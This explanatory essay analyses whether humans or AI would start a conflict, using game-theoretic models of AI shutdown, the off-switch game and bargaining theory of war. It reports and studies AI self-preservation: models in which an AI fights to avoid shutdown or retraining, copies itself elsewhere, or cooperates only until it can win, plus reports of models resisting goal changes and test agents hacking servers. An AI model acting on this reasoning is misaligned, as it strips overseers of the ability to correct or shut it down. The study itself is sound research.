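# Who would start a conflict between humans and AI, and whether they would fight over resources

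## What it means to start a conflict, and what it means to compete for resources

In a conflict between humans and artificial intelligence (AI), people and advanced AI systems would try to disable, disempower or destroy each other. No such conflict has happened on a large scale. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have imagined one for a century, and since the 2000s computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have studied how one might begin. One common claim is that people would start the conflict by attacking AI systems, shutting them down or misusing them. Another is that it would grow out of competition for energy, land, materials and computing power.

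The claim that humans would start a conflict with AI is about who acts first, and the claim that they would fight over resources is about the reason for the conflict. Both can be true. Suppose the residents of a town cut the power line to a data center, a building full of the computers that run AI, because it has pushed up their electricity bills. People have acted first, and they have done it over a resource. Either claim can also be true without the other, or both can be false. If a company deletes an AI system because it gives bad advice, people have acted first, but not over a resource. If an AI takes over a power station to run more copies of itself, the AI has acted first, and over a resource. If an AI locks out its operators because they are about to switch it off, it has acted first to keep itself running.

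*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article by Salib and Goldstein on whether legal rights for AI could prevent violence, argues that humans and AIs with different goals will compete for the resources they need to pursue them. It considers a second problem worse. Owners will want to shut down an AI whose goals they do not share, and an AI that is shut down cannot achieve anything. This second dispute is over the AI's existence, so it would remain even if both sides had all the resources they needed.

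The claim that humans and AI would fight over resources is informative only if "resources" means things like energy, land, materials and computing power. If survival or freedom from interference also counts as a resource, then every conflict is about resources.

### Where the two claims come from

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labor), into science fiction. Its manufactured servants revolt, kill most of humanity, and lose the secret of making more robots. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew because their willingness to shut it down seems to endanger the mission. In both stories the machines strike first, but for a reason people gave them rather than a shortage of resources.

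Researchers later shifted their attention from AI that intends harm to AI that causes harm as a by-product of pursuing another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is an AI built only to make paperclips, which would have reason to use all the world's resources for paperclips and to stop people from switching it off. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared such an AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. The claim that humans and AI would fight over resources got most of its present form from this line of thought. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that these thinkers had neglected the older worry that an AI might come to see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them.

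### Conflict, trigger and cause

A conflict starts when one side acts against another whose interests oppose its own. Disliking driverless taxis doesn't start one, but putting a traffic cone on a taxi's hood so that its sensors fail and it stops does, on a small scale. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, calls this "coning" and describes it as an established protest tactic. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses "conflict" more broadly to include clashing interests, and keeps "war" for fighting that is large-scale, violent and sustained. The distinction is useful because most disputes never turn violent, since both sides lose something by violence.

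The *trigger* is the act that turns opposed interests into a conflict. The *underlying cause* is whatever set the interests against each other. If two neighbors argue for years over a single parking space until one lets the air out of the other's tires, deflating the tires is the trigger and competition for the space is the underlying cause. A promise to leave the tires alone would be welcome, but both neighbors would still want the space.

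Knowing the cause of a conflict does not tell us who will trigger it. Goldstein cites the Greek historian Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. When one side is getting stronger, the other may attack while it still can, or the rising side may expect that attack and strike first. Goldstein thinks AI and humanity could be in this position, with AI as the rising side, so the same analysis can reasonably lead to a forecast that people would start the conflict or that AI would. Two sides can also fight because each fears what the other will be able to do later, even if resources are plentiful today.

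### The AI in question, and what it might want

Most of this literature concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that can do most human work and carry out long plans in the world. For example, an AGI could spend six months opening a shop in another town, finding premises, hiring builders and ordering stock without supervision, and then take on a completely different job. A chess program does not qualify because it can only play chess. Salib and Goldstein define the term by what a system can do, so an AGI need not be conscious.

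An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that the people responsible for it do not want. Salib and Goldstein retell a case from OpenAI, where researchers trained a program to steer a boat in a racing video game and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. Instead of racing, the program learned to spin in circles in a small lagoon, hitting the same balloons over and over. This was harmless, but it was still misalignment because the program became good at something its makers had not meant to ask for.

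An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps to reach other goals. Money is a familiar example, since a person saving for a boat and a person saving for a child's education both want it. For an AI, the usual examples are staying switched on and having more computing power, since either would help with almost any task. An AI with a harmless purpose could therefore end up wanting what people have, although how far that wanting would go is disputed.

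A *rival input* is a resource that one party's use takes away from another. Two cooks can use the same recipe at once, but not the same oven. Electricity on a crowded grid is also a rival input. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, and a June 2026 poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. AI is causing real competition for electricity, but the competitors today are households and companies. The data centers run AI because their owners want them to. Whether an AI with its own goals would need the same things people need is a separate question.

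### Attacking an AI, provoking it, or directing it at other people

The claim that people would start a conflict covers at least three different kinds of behavior.

Salib and Goldstein define a human "attack" on an AI very broadly, as anything people do to keep a misaligned AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. Taken literally, this means that a company starts a conflict whenever it withdraws a badly behaved chatbot, as software companies routinely do. "Start" carries no blame here, and the company may be entirely right to act. The broad definition also makes it rather easy for the claim that people would attack first to be true, since by this definition they already do so all the time. Whether the conflict goes any further depends on whether the AI can resist.

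People might instead provoke an AI by giving it a reason to strike before they do. Totschnig argues that the search for ways to keep an AGI under control could bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. His scenario depends on each side being able to hurt the other. Goldstein similarly argues that if states hold capable AI systems in something like slavery, those systems have a powerful incentive to begin a civil war. In these cases the AI strikes first, but human conduct is part of the cause. Whether to say that people started the conflict is partly a choice of words. I don't think the choice matters much, as long as nobody takes "people helped to cause it" to mean "people struck first".

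People might also direct an AI against other people, which researchers call misuse. Salib and Goldstein distinguish this from misalignment, where the harm comes from the AI system itself and not from its user. Terrorist groups have already pursued chemical and biological attacks, and an AI that could do the expert work would make such attacks cheaper and remove the need to recruit scientists who share the group's cause. Misuse in itself is a conflict among humans, with AI as the weapon. Salib and Goldstein admit in a footnote that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is less clear when somebody deliberately gives a harmful goal to a system that can make long-term plans. Such a system may go on pursuing the goal after the person who set it has lost control or had second thoughts. Humans could also face hostile machines without any misalignment. If two hostile groups each build an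 AI that faithfully serves its own side, each AI will work against the other group and its AI.

Some people have already turned to violence over AI, sometimes because of the resources it uses and sometimes for other reasons. In 2026 a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands without electricity, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the attackers gave energy use as their reason and demanded to "switch off the greed for energy". *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026) describes how 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis politician, where someone had also left a note reading "No Data Centers". According to the criminal complaint, the man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, feared instead that AI would drive humanity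 extinct.

Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, sees such attacks as an emerging driver of terrorism in Europe and North America, and Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, found local officials facing threats over data centers. But the targets were people and power grids. No AI system had anything to gain or lose, and none could have retaliated. The cases are decent evidence that a few people will use force over AI and its electricity use, but much weaker evidence about a war with AI. They are also unrepresentative of the wider opposition. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, most of that opposition is lawful and concerns practical matters such as electricity prices, water use and noise.

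### How powerful the AI is

Both questions have different answers for a weak AI and a strong one. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power.

Low-power systems are those that humans can reliably control, even when their interests clash sharply. The article's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which its owner could turn off instantly. At this level, only people can start a conflict, and switching the system off ends it. The electricity it uses is simply an expense for whoever runs it. The serious danger comes from people who use such a system against others. Newer models fit this description less well. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI gained access to the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers.

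Moderate-power systems have roughly human-level abilities, give or take a wide margin. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control. It could carry out cyberattacks or help make a biological weapon, as dangerous groups of people can, and it could also copy itself and work around the clock. But it might lose a conflict, and it has to take that into account. Who would start a conflict and whether the two sides would fight over resources are both open questions at this level. Either side could move first, each has to guess what the other is planning, and an ordinary decision to switch a system off could start a fight. Competition for resources gives both sides a reason to fight, but also a reason not to, because fighting would destroy some of the resources.

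High-power systems are those that could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to, which is a demanding standard. Salib and Goldstein argue that to fight without worrying about its losses, an AI would need devastating weapons that took almost no resources to make and left the world's resources intact. It would also have to act before the losing side could destroy those resources out of spite. Goldstein excludes such systems from his theory of war because a conflict that one-sided, like a person stepping on an anthill, needs no theory of war to explain it. If humans faced such an AI, it would hardly matter who acted first. Whether or not people attacked it, their fate would depend on whether its goals left room for them and whether it wanted the resources they were using.

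Salib and Goldstein focus on AI systems with moderate power because they think that is where law can make a difference, and they expect such systems to dominate in the short and medium term. Their levels of power depend on more than intelligence. Even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human mind, might not count as high-power if it still had something to gain from dealing with people. A single scale of power is also imprecise because an AI's abilities may be uneven. Goldstein expects AI systems to have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses by human standards, and one could imagine a system that breaks into computers better than any person alive but cannot repair the power line it depends on.

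AI systems also don't stay at one level. Goldstein points out that their abilities sometimes improve in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to predict when a system will reach the next level. An AI that its owners could safely switch off this year might have a successor next year that could resist. So who would start a conflict depends partly on when the dispute reaches a crisis.

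## How a decision to switch off an AI could start a conflict

Suppose a company runs an AGI that does useful work but spends part of its effort on goals the company does not share. The company has trained a better version and plans to delete the old one on Friday. Salib and Goldstein argue that, under present law, an ordinary business decision like this could lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off than peace.

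### Why the owner would do it and the AI would resist

The law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it, like any other software, so the owner may copy, change or destroy it at will. The owner also has a reason to replace an AI when another would share more of the owner's goals. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner pays for all of the AI's computing time and owns everything it earns, so any effort the old system puts into its own goals is a loss to the owner. The AI has no spare time or money of its own to use for those goals instead.

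The AI would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't pursue its goals afterward. Retraining is nearly as bad as deletion for achieving those goals, since the retrained system will pursue different ones. In tests, some existing models have resisted attempts to change their goals.

If an AGI resisted being shut down, for instance by copying itself to computers elsewhere, the police and perhaps the army would help its owner. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this, so it would have a reason to act against everyone who might help the owner, which could mean most of humanity. If it killed only one executive to prevent a shutdown, it would face reprisals from many more people. Likewise, people who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to worry about its return. Salib and Goldstein conclude that either side, if it attacked at all, would try to disable the other permanently.

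An AI's owner benefits from replacing it, but everyone shares the risk that it will retaliate. In a podcast interview about the article (Filan, 2025), Salib said that the law in effect lets one chief executive's payoffs determine what all humans do.

Suppose the replacement is worth $1 billion to the company, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the old AI will fight back and do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company would bear only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead.

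The same split between private benefit and public risk can also discourage a shutdown. Leaving a misaligned AI running may endanger the public too, and a company that earns money from it might keep it running for too long. The comparison between 40% and 80% assumes that a better replacement exists. Without one, an owner might put up with an AI that has some goals of its own, as employers do with employees. So the law lets a company that bears little of the risk make a decision that could affect everyone, but the company won't necessarily choose to shut the AI down.

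### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in the economist's sense, where each side's result depends on what both sides choose. The players are "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single decision-maker. Each can attack the other or ignore it and pursue its own goals. The numbers measure how well each side does by its own standards, and only their order matters.

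| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000 each | Humans 5000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5000 | 3000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if they ignored each other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. A promise not to attack would not help, because each side would do better by breaking it.

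In this table, a side has two reasons to attack. If it expects an attack, it does better to fight (1000) than to be caught unprepared (0). If it expects its opponent to stay peaceful, it can gain 2000 more from victory than from peace, because the winner can use the resources that the loser would have used. A shutdown may trigger the fight, but in this version of the game the fight is partly over resources.

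The payoffs also depend on the assumptions that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, that a war between two prepared sides destroys more than a one-sided attack, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein consider these assumptions reasonable and point out that classic models of rivalry between great powers are similar. They acknowledge that different payoffs would produce different games, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

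The game does not determine who would start the conflict, because both sides choose at the same moment. In the story before the game, the owner acts first by deciding on a shutdown, but an AI that anticipated the decision could act before the owner carried it out. The order would depend on details that the game leaves out, such as how quickly each side could prepare and whether the company announces retirements publicly, as OpenAI did for several models in January 2026.

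The payoffs also don't match the broad definition of "attack", which includes routine shutdowns and retraining. They describe an all-out struggle with weapons, collateral damage and a risk of counterattack, so they fit only an AI of moderate power. Salib accepted this limit when Filan raised it, agreeing that an AI that could win with little loss would prefer war to peace and so face no dilemma.

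Choosing "Ignore" would also be hard for people, because it means letting a misaligned AGI pursue its own goals, presumably on computers that somebody would have to provide. Salib told Filan that the world has a lot of resources and that the two sides could in theory divide them. There may be enough for both in the solar system, but the company in the example needs its data center for the new model next week. The payoff of 3000 that humans get from peace is based on the assumption that they can spare whatever the AI would take.

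Treating all AIs as one player is another simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it by arguing that the first AGI might have no rivals, and that millions of copies with identical goals could act together. But when a company replaces one AI with another, the new one gets the old one's computers, so the two may not be on the same side if their goals differ.

### When suspicion is enough

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lone attacker gets more than the 3000 that peace brings. Salib and Goldstein set the attacker's payoff at 5000 and also try 3999, but nothing lower. A lower payoff is worth considering, partly because a war might wreck the chip factories and power stations that the winner hoped to take over.

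Suppose a lone attacker gets only 2500. Attacking a peaceful opponent now brings less than mutual peace does, so neither side has anything to gain from a war. But if one side attacks, the other still does better by attacking too (1000) than by not fighting back (0). So each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If the other side will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3000*q* on average, and attacking is worth 2500*q* + 1000(1 − *q*), or 1000 + 1500*q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above two thirds. An AI that puts the chance of a human attack at 30% holds back, but at 40% it attacks. People face the same calculation, and they also have to guess how suspicious the AI is of them. A false report that a company was about to delete its AI could start a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

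Game theorists call this a *stag hunt* or an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein expect this kind of game if AIs receive certain legal rights, and they write that in a stag hunt "uncertainty produces all the danger". If one side could prove that it would not attack, the other would not attack either. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a proof would invite an attack, because each side gains the most by attacking a peaceful opponent.

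The amount of suspicion needed to start a war also depends on the payoffs. If a lone attacker gets 2000, each side holds back as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If a lone attacker gets 2900, each side needs to be about 91% confident that the other will hold back. Nobody knows what the real payoffs would be, or even whether a lone attacker would get more or less than 3000. The game is a good argument that a war could be rational for both sides, but weak evidence that one would happen.

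Mutual war could also be worse for each side than defeat. The game then becomes *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A side that was sure of being attacked would do better to give in, so each side would have a reason to commit itself to fighting before the other did. Salib and Goldstein mention this possibility but do not pursue it. It seems less likely to apply to humans, because giving in would mean losing control permanently, and people might well fight a hopeless war to prevent that.

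### What an AI would give up to avoid a shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the AI's side in more detail. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward *r* for every step in which it keeps running. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the AI, multiplying it by a *discount factor* *g* below 1. A more patient AI has a higher *g*. With *g* = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now.

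At each step, people shut the AI down for good with probability *p*. The AI can accept that risk or fight to remove it. In the model, fighting always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can switch the AI off. Fighting takes one step, in which the AI earns nothing, and has a one-time cost *C*.

If the AI accepts the risk, it earns *r* now. It earns *r* at the next step only if it is still running, which has probability 1 − *p*, and it discounts that reward by *g*. Each later step multiplies the value by *g*(1 − *p*) again, so the total is

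*r* + *g*(1 − *p*)*r* + *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

If the AI fights, it pays *C* now and collects the full reward at every later step:

−*C* + *gr* + *g*²*r* + … = −*C* + *gr* / (1 − *g*).

The gain from fighting is the difference between the two:

−*C* + *gr* / (1 − *g*) − *r* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI (*g* = 0.99) that faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, accepting the risk is worth about 50.25*r* and fighting is worth 99*r* minus its cost. So the AI fights if the cost is below about 48.75*r*, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. The small risk matters this much because it recurs at every step and the AI gives weight to rewards far in the future.

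When *g* is 0.99 and people never shut the AI down (*p* = 0), accepting their control is worth 100*r* and fighting is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI never fights, because it would lose *C* and one step's reward and gain nothing. Accepting control is still better when the chance of shutdown is below about one in 10,000 per step, even if *C* is zero.

Whether an AI would fight depends as much on its patience as on its risk of being shut down. Saklakov calculates that an AI with *g* = 0.9 that faces a 10% chance of shutdown at each step would fight only if its losses from fighting were below about 3.7*r*. One with *g* = 0.5 would not fight even if it had a 50% chance of being shut down at each step and would lose nothing by fighting. A short-sighted AI is therefore safer in this respect but less useful for long projects, and companies that want an AGI to carry out plans over months are trying to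 build a patient one.

### Fear of shutdown and the wish for more

The AI in this model earns the same reward after victory as before, so its only reason to fight is to stay switched on. To add resources as a second motive, suppose that victory also gives the AI more computing power or energy, and that this raises its reward at every later step by a fraction *k*. With *g* = 0.99, fighting is then worth 99(1 + *k*)*r* − *C*.

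If the AI has no chance of being shut down, peace is worth 100*r* to it. If it would lose 10*r* by fighting, it fights when 99(1 + *k*) is more than 110, so *k* must be above about 11%. An AI that faced no risk of shutdown would still attack people if victory made it more than about 11% better off at every step.

If there is again a 1% chance of shutdown and the AI still loses 10*r* by fighting, it fights even if victory brings it nothing extra. It does so even if lasting damage from the war leaves it with up to 39% less reward at every step. Such a conflict would not be over resources, since the AI would be giving up resources to stay switched on.

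A believable promise never to shut the AI down would remove its reason to fight in the second case but not in the first. It would also take away people's main way of dealing with an AI that turns out to be dangerous. How large *k* is depends on the AI's goal. An AI that has to keep one building at a steady temperature has little use for a second power station, so its *k* would be close to zero. An AI that tries to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another power station.

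### If the AI might lose

Saklakov assumes that the AI always wins, to keep the analysis simple. That suits an AI so powerful that nobody could stop it. But an AI of moderate power could lose an all-out conflict, and the assumption leaves out that risk, which is the AI's main reason for caution.

Now suppose the AI wins with probability *s*, and that if it loses, people shut it down and it earns nothing more. With *g* = 0.99 and no extra reward for winning, fighting is worth 99*sr* − *C*. The table shows the results of the formulas above for different risks of shutdown.

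| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of accepting the risk | Highest cost worth paying if victory is certain | Lowest chance of victory at which the AI fights, if the cost is 10*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*r* | Never fights | Never fights |
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 8*r* | Never fights |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 48.75*r* | 61% |
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 89.8*r* | 19% |
| 100% | *r* | 98*r* | 11% |

At a 1% risk of shutdown, an AI with an even chance of victory would not fight, even if fighting itself caused it no losses. Its expected reward from fighting would be half of 99*r*, slightly less than the 50.25*r* it can expect by doing nothing. Uncertainty about victory also weakens the resource motive. With no risk of shutdown, a loss of 10*r* from fighting and an even chance of defeat, victory would have to improve the AI's reward by about 122%, instead of the 11% needed if victory were certain.

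The last row applies to a decision to switch off an AI. Once the AI is certain that people will shut it down at the next step, an 11% chance of victory is enough to make it fight. The day before, with the same abilities, it would have stayed peaceful if it had thought the risk of shutdown was only 1%. Announcing a shutdown could therefore trigger a conflict that a vague possibility of shutdown would not. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would not help much because, as Salib and Goldstein argue, an AI that already expects deletion has little left to lose.

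Saklakov notes that the analysis becomes more complicated if the AI's chances of winning improve with time. Suppose they are 50% now but will be 90% in 20 steps, with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and a loss of 10*r* from fighting. Fighting now is worth 39.5*r*, never fighting 50.25*r*, and waiting 20 steps before fighting about 69.6*r*. The AI's best plan is therefore to cooperate now and fight later. Good behavior is then poor evidence of peaceful intentions, and people who understood this would have a reason for a preventive attack, made before the AI becomes too strong.

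People also respond to what they expect the AI to do. Saklakov adds a second game in which humans either trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by fighting. Either the AI attacks, or people expect an attack and shut it down before it can. This result does not show who would move first either, even though both sides are rational and know each other's incentives.

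The paper's conclusion is too strong when fear is the AI's only motive. Its calculation of the AI's gain assumes a fixed risk of shutdown, but by its definition, people who trust the AI let it run without intervening. If they do, the risk falls to zero and the AI has no reason to fight. Either peace or conflict is then stable if both sides expect it, much as in the stag hunt. Saklakov comes close to this point when he remarks that an AI has more reason to fight if it expects an imminent human attack. However, if victory would also bring the AI enough extra resources, trust does not remove its reason to fight, and the paper's conclusion holds.

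People might strike first against an AI that had no wish to fight, unless they could see that it was harmless. Saklakov argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could require more computation than anyone can carry out. If a company could not tell a harmless AI from one that was waiting for a better chance of winning, it might shut both down.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

In both of these models, the AI knows what it wants and a shutdown can only get in its way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, which in effect disables the off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the plan and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch.

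For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, and the human knows her own interests, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 6 on average, so the robot prefers to leave the switch working, because a shutdown would prevent a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the plan could turn out either good or bad.

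The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, still well above the 2 from acting at once. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is no better than acting at once. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would bypass the switch if it expected her to be wrong more than 1% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

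Sometimes an AI is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. But an overconfident AI might judge all humans equally unfit to use one. A robot that is completely certain of what a human wants will leave its off switch working only if the human never makes a mistake.

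Later papers also discuss this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the plan's value as a random draw that the human can see and the robot cannot, and also warns that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants. If she is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain about what she wants or it will disable the switch, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will defer to her.

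Designers cannot solve the problem by making an AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies does less good for the people it serves, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. An owner who wants more work from an AI may therefore be tempted to make it more confident. In the model, the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision about whether to switch it off. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

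The off-switch game gives good reason to think that a capable AI would not inevitably resist shutdown. But it answers Salib and Goldstein only if developers can build an AI that really takes human interests as its goal and remains properly unsure what those interests are. The AGI in the prisoner's dilemma has goals of its own. If its owner reaches for the switch, the AGI learns something about what the owner wants, but it has no reason to think that being shut down would serve its own goals.

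## Why a dispute over resources may or may not end in a fight

Suppose an AI with goals of its own wants the electricity from a power station that a city depends on. Fighting over the electricity could wreck the power station. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why countries go to war when they could agree beforehand on the outcome they expect and avoid the losses of fighting. Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI.

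### Deals that both sides prefer to war

In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. If they don't agree, they can fight. Each has a 50% chance of winning the whole $100, but fighting costs each of them $20, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Goldstein's version treats the contested resources as a stock of size 1. A war destroys a share *d* of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. If side A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. B will refuse any deal that gives it less, so the most A can get by agreement is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys 20% of the stock, war is worth 0.4 to each. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both than fighting,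 and these splits make up the *bargaining range*.

The range of splits that both sides prefer to war is always as wide as the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and A's chance of winning rises to 90%, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92 for A, but it is still 0.2 wide. There is still a range when resources are scarcer, because both sides would rather divide them than fight over what a war leaves. Scarcity therefore doesn't explain why a dispute between people and AI would end in a fight.

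Although a deal exists, the present arrangement may be far outside the range both sides would accept. Under the law that Salib and Goldstein describe, an AI owns nothing, so its share is zero. An AI with an even chance of winning a war could expect 0.4 from it, and so would prefer war to the present arrangement. To keep the peace, people would have to give the AI something, and a company used to owning everything its AI earns might see no reason to do so.

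Fearon's result also requires that the two sides can divide what they want, and that neither prefers a gamble to a sure share equal to the gamble's average payoff. He doubts that many disputes are over things that truly can't be divided, since one side can usually compensate the other with money or something else. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. An AI's survival is harder to divide than electricity, but a company could store a copy of a retired system or run it for a few hours a week.

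A taste for gambling could be a bigger problem with AI. An AI might want to finish a single calculation that needs 70% of the stock, and have no use for a smaller share. If it had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the stock, victory would leave it with 80%, so fighting would give it an even chance of finishing. Humans would rather fight than give up more than 60%, so no fixed split suits both. A lottery that gave the AI a 55% chance of the whole stock would still be better for both than war. But Baliga and Sjöström (2024), citing the political scientist Robert Powell, note in *Causes of War* that the two sides may be unable to commit to accepting the result of a coin toss.

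An explanation of a war has to identify what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal or sticking to it. Goldstein thinks three obstacles would be unusually serious between humans and AI: disagreement about who would win, rapid growth in AI's power, and a lack of shared limits that could keep a war small.

### Disagreement about who would win

If both sides are confident enough of victory, no deal will satisfy them both. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the stock, so each side demands a share of at least 0.8 times its estimated chance of winning. If each puts its chances at 60%, each demands at least 48% of the stock, and they can still agree because the total is 96%. If each puts its chances at 70%, each demands at least 56%, and no division can meet both demands because they total 112%. In this example, a deal is impossible only if the two estimates add up to more than 125%, so mild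 overconfidence doesn't rule one out.

Goldstein gives several reasons why the outcome of a war with AI would be hard to predict. Researchers measure AI systems largely by their test scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a chance of winning a war. No such war has happened before, and it might depend on control of computers and information instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm machines. Researchers also know little about how an AI will pursue its goals, and its behavior can change in unfamiliar surroundings.

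The two sides could be equally unsure who would win and still agree on the odds, with each putting its chances at 50%. Goldstein therefore gives reasons why their estimates might diverge. An AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Either side may bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows much about AI's abilities. Many people also assume that AI will always be docile, so their leaders may treat victory as certain. In the example, the bargaining range would then disappear if the AI put its own chances of winning anywhere above 25%.

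By Fearon's standard, some of these are not reasons for *rational* parties to fight. Two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. Goldstein assumes that both sides act more or less rationally, which is hard to reconcile with his point about different ways of reasoning. But that point may still hold in practice. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis did what rational leaders should do and lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side refused to back down. He suggests that limits on people's reasoning may explain such disagreements better than secret information does.

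Secrets can still block a deal when revealing them would destroy their value. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence than Russia about the forces on both sides. According to Fearon, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but they couldn't persuade Russia of their strength. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims alone, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. An AI that had found a way into a power grid's control system would face much the same problem. To prove its strength, it would have to show people the weakness it had found, and they would fix it.

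Baliga and Sjöström describe a more general form of this problem, in which no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace because the sides don't know each other's military strength. A strong side will settle only for a large share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong to get the same share unless pretending risks war. This makes a fight more likely, but we can't tell from it which side would start one, since either could overrate its chances.

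### An AI that is growing stronger

Two sides can go to war even if they agree about everything. A *commitment problem* arises when both would prefer a deal to fighting but one side cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal. This often happens when one side is growing more powerful, and the other may then launch a *preventive attack* before its rival becomes too strong. A *pre-emptive attack*, by contrast, targets a party that the attacker expects to strike soon.

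In a simple example, humans and AI have a stock of 1 to share in each of two periods. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second. A war destroys 20% of the stock, and whoever wins in the first period keeps what is left in both periods.

War now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per period to humans, or 1.28 over both. If they keep the peace, the AI will be the stronger side in the second period and will need to offer them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Humans would therefore need 1.12 in the first period to make peace worthwhile. The whole stock is only 1, so the AI couldn't offer them enough even by giving up everything it has.

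| | Humans, both periods | AI, both periods |
|---|---|---|
| **War in the first period** | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| **AI gives up everything now, humans get 0.16 later** | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| **Binding deal that gives humans 0.7 each time** | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Both sides would do better under the binding deal than in a war. But in the second period the AI could take 0.84 instead of the 0.3 it had promised to accept, and humans would be too weak to stop it. Humans can foresee this, so they attack while they are still likely to win.

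Humans have the motive to strike first here even if they are sure the AI will never attack them. As Fearon explains, a declining country starts a preventive war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Such a conflict would be over future shares of resources rather than a present shortage.

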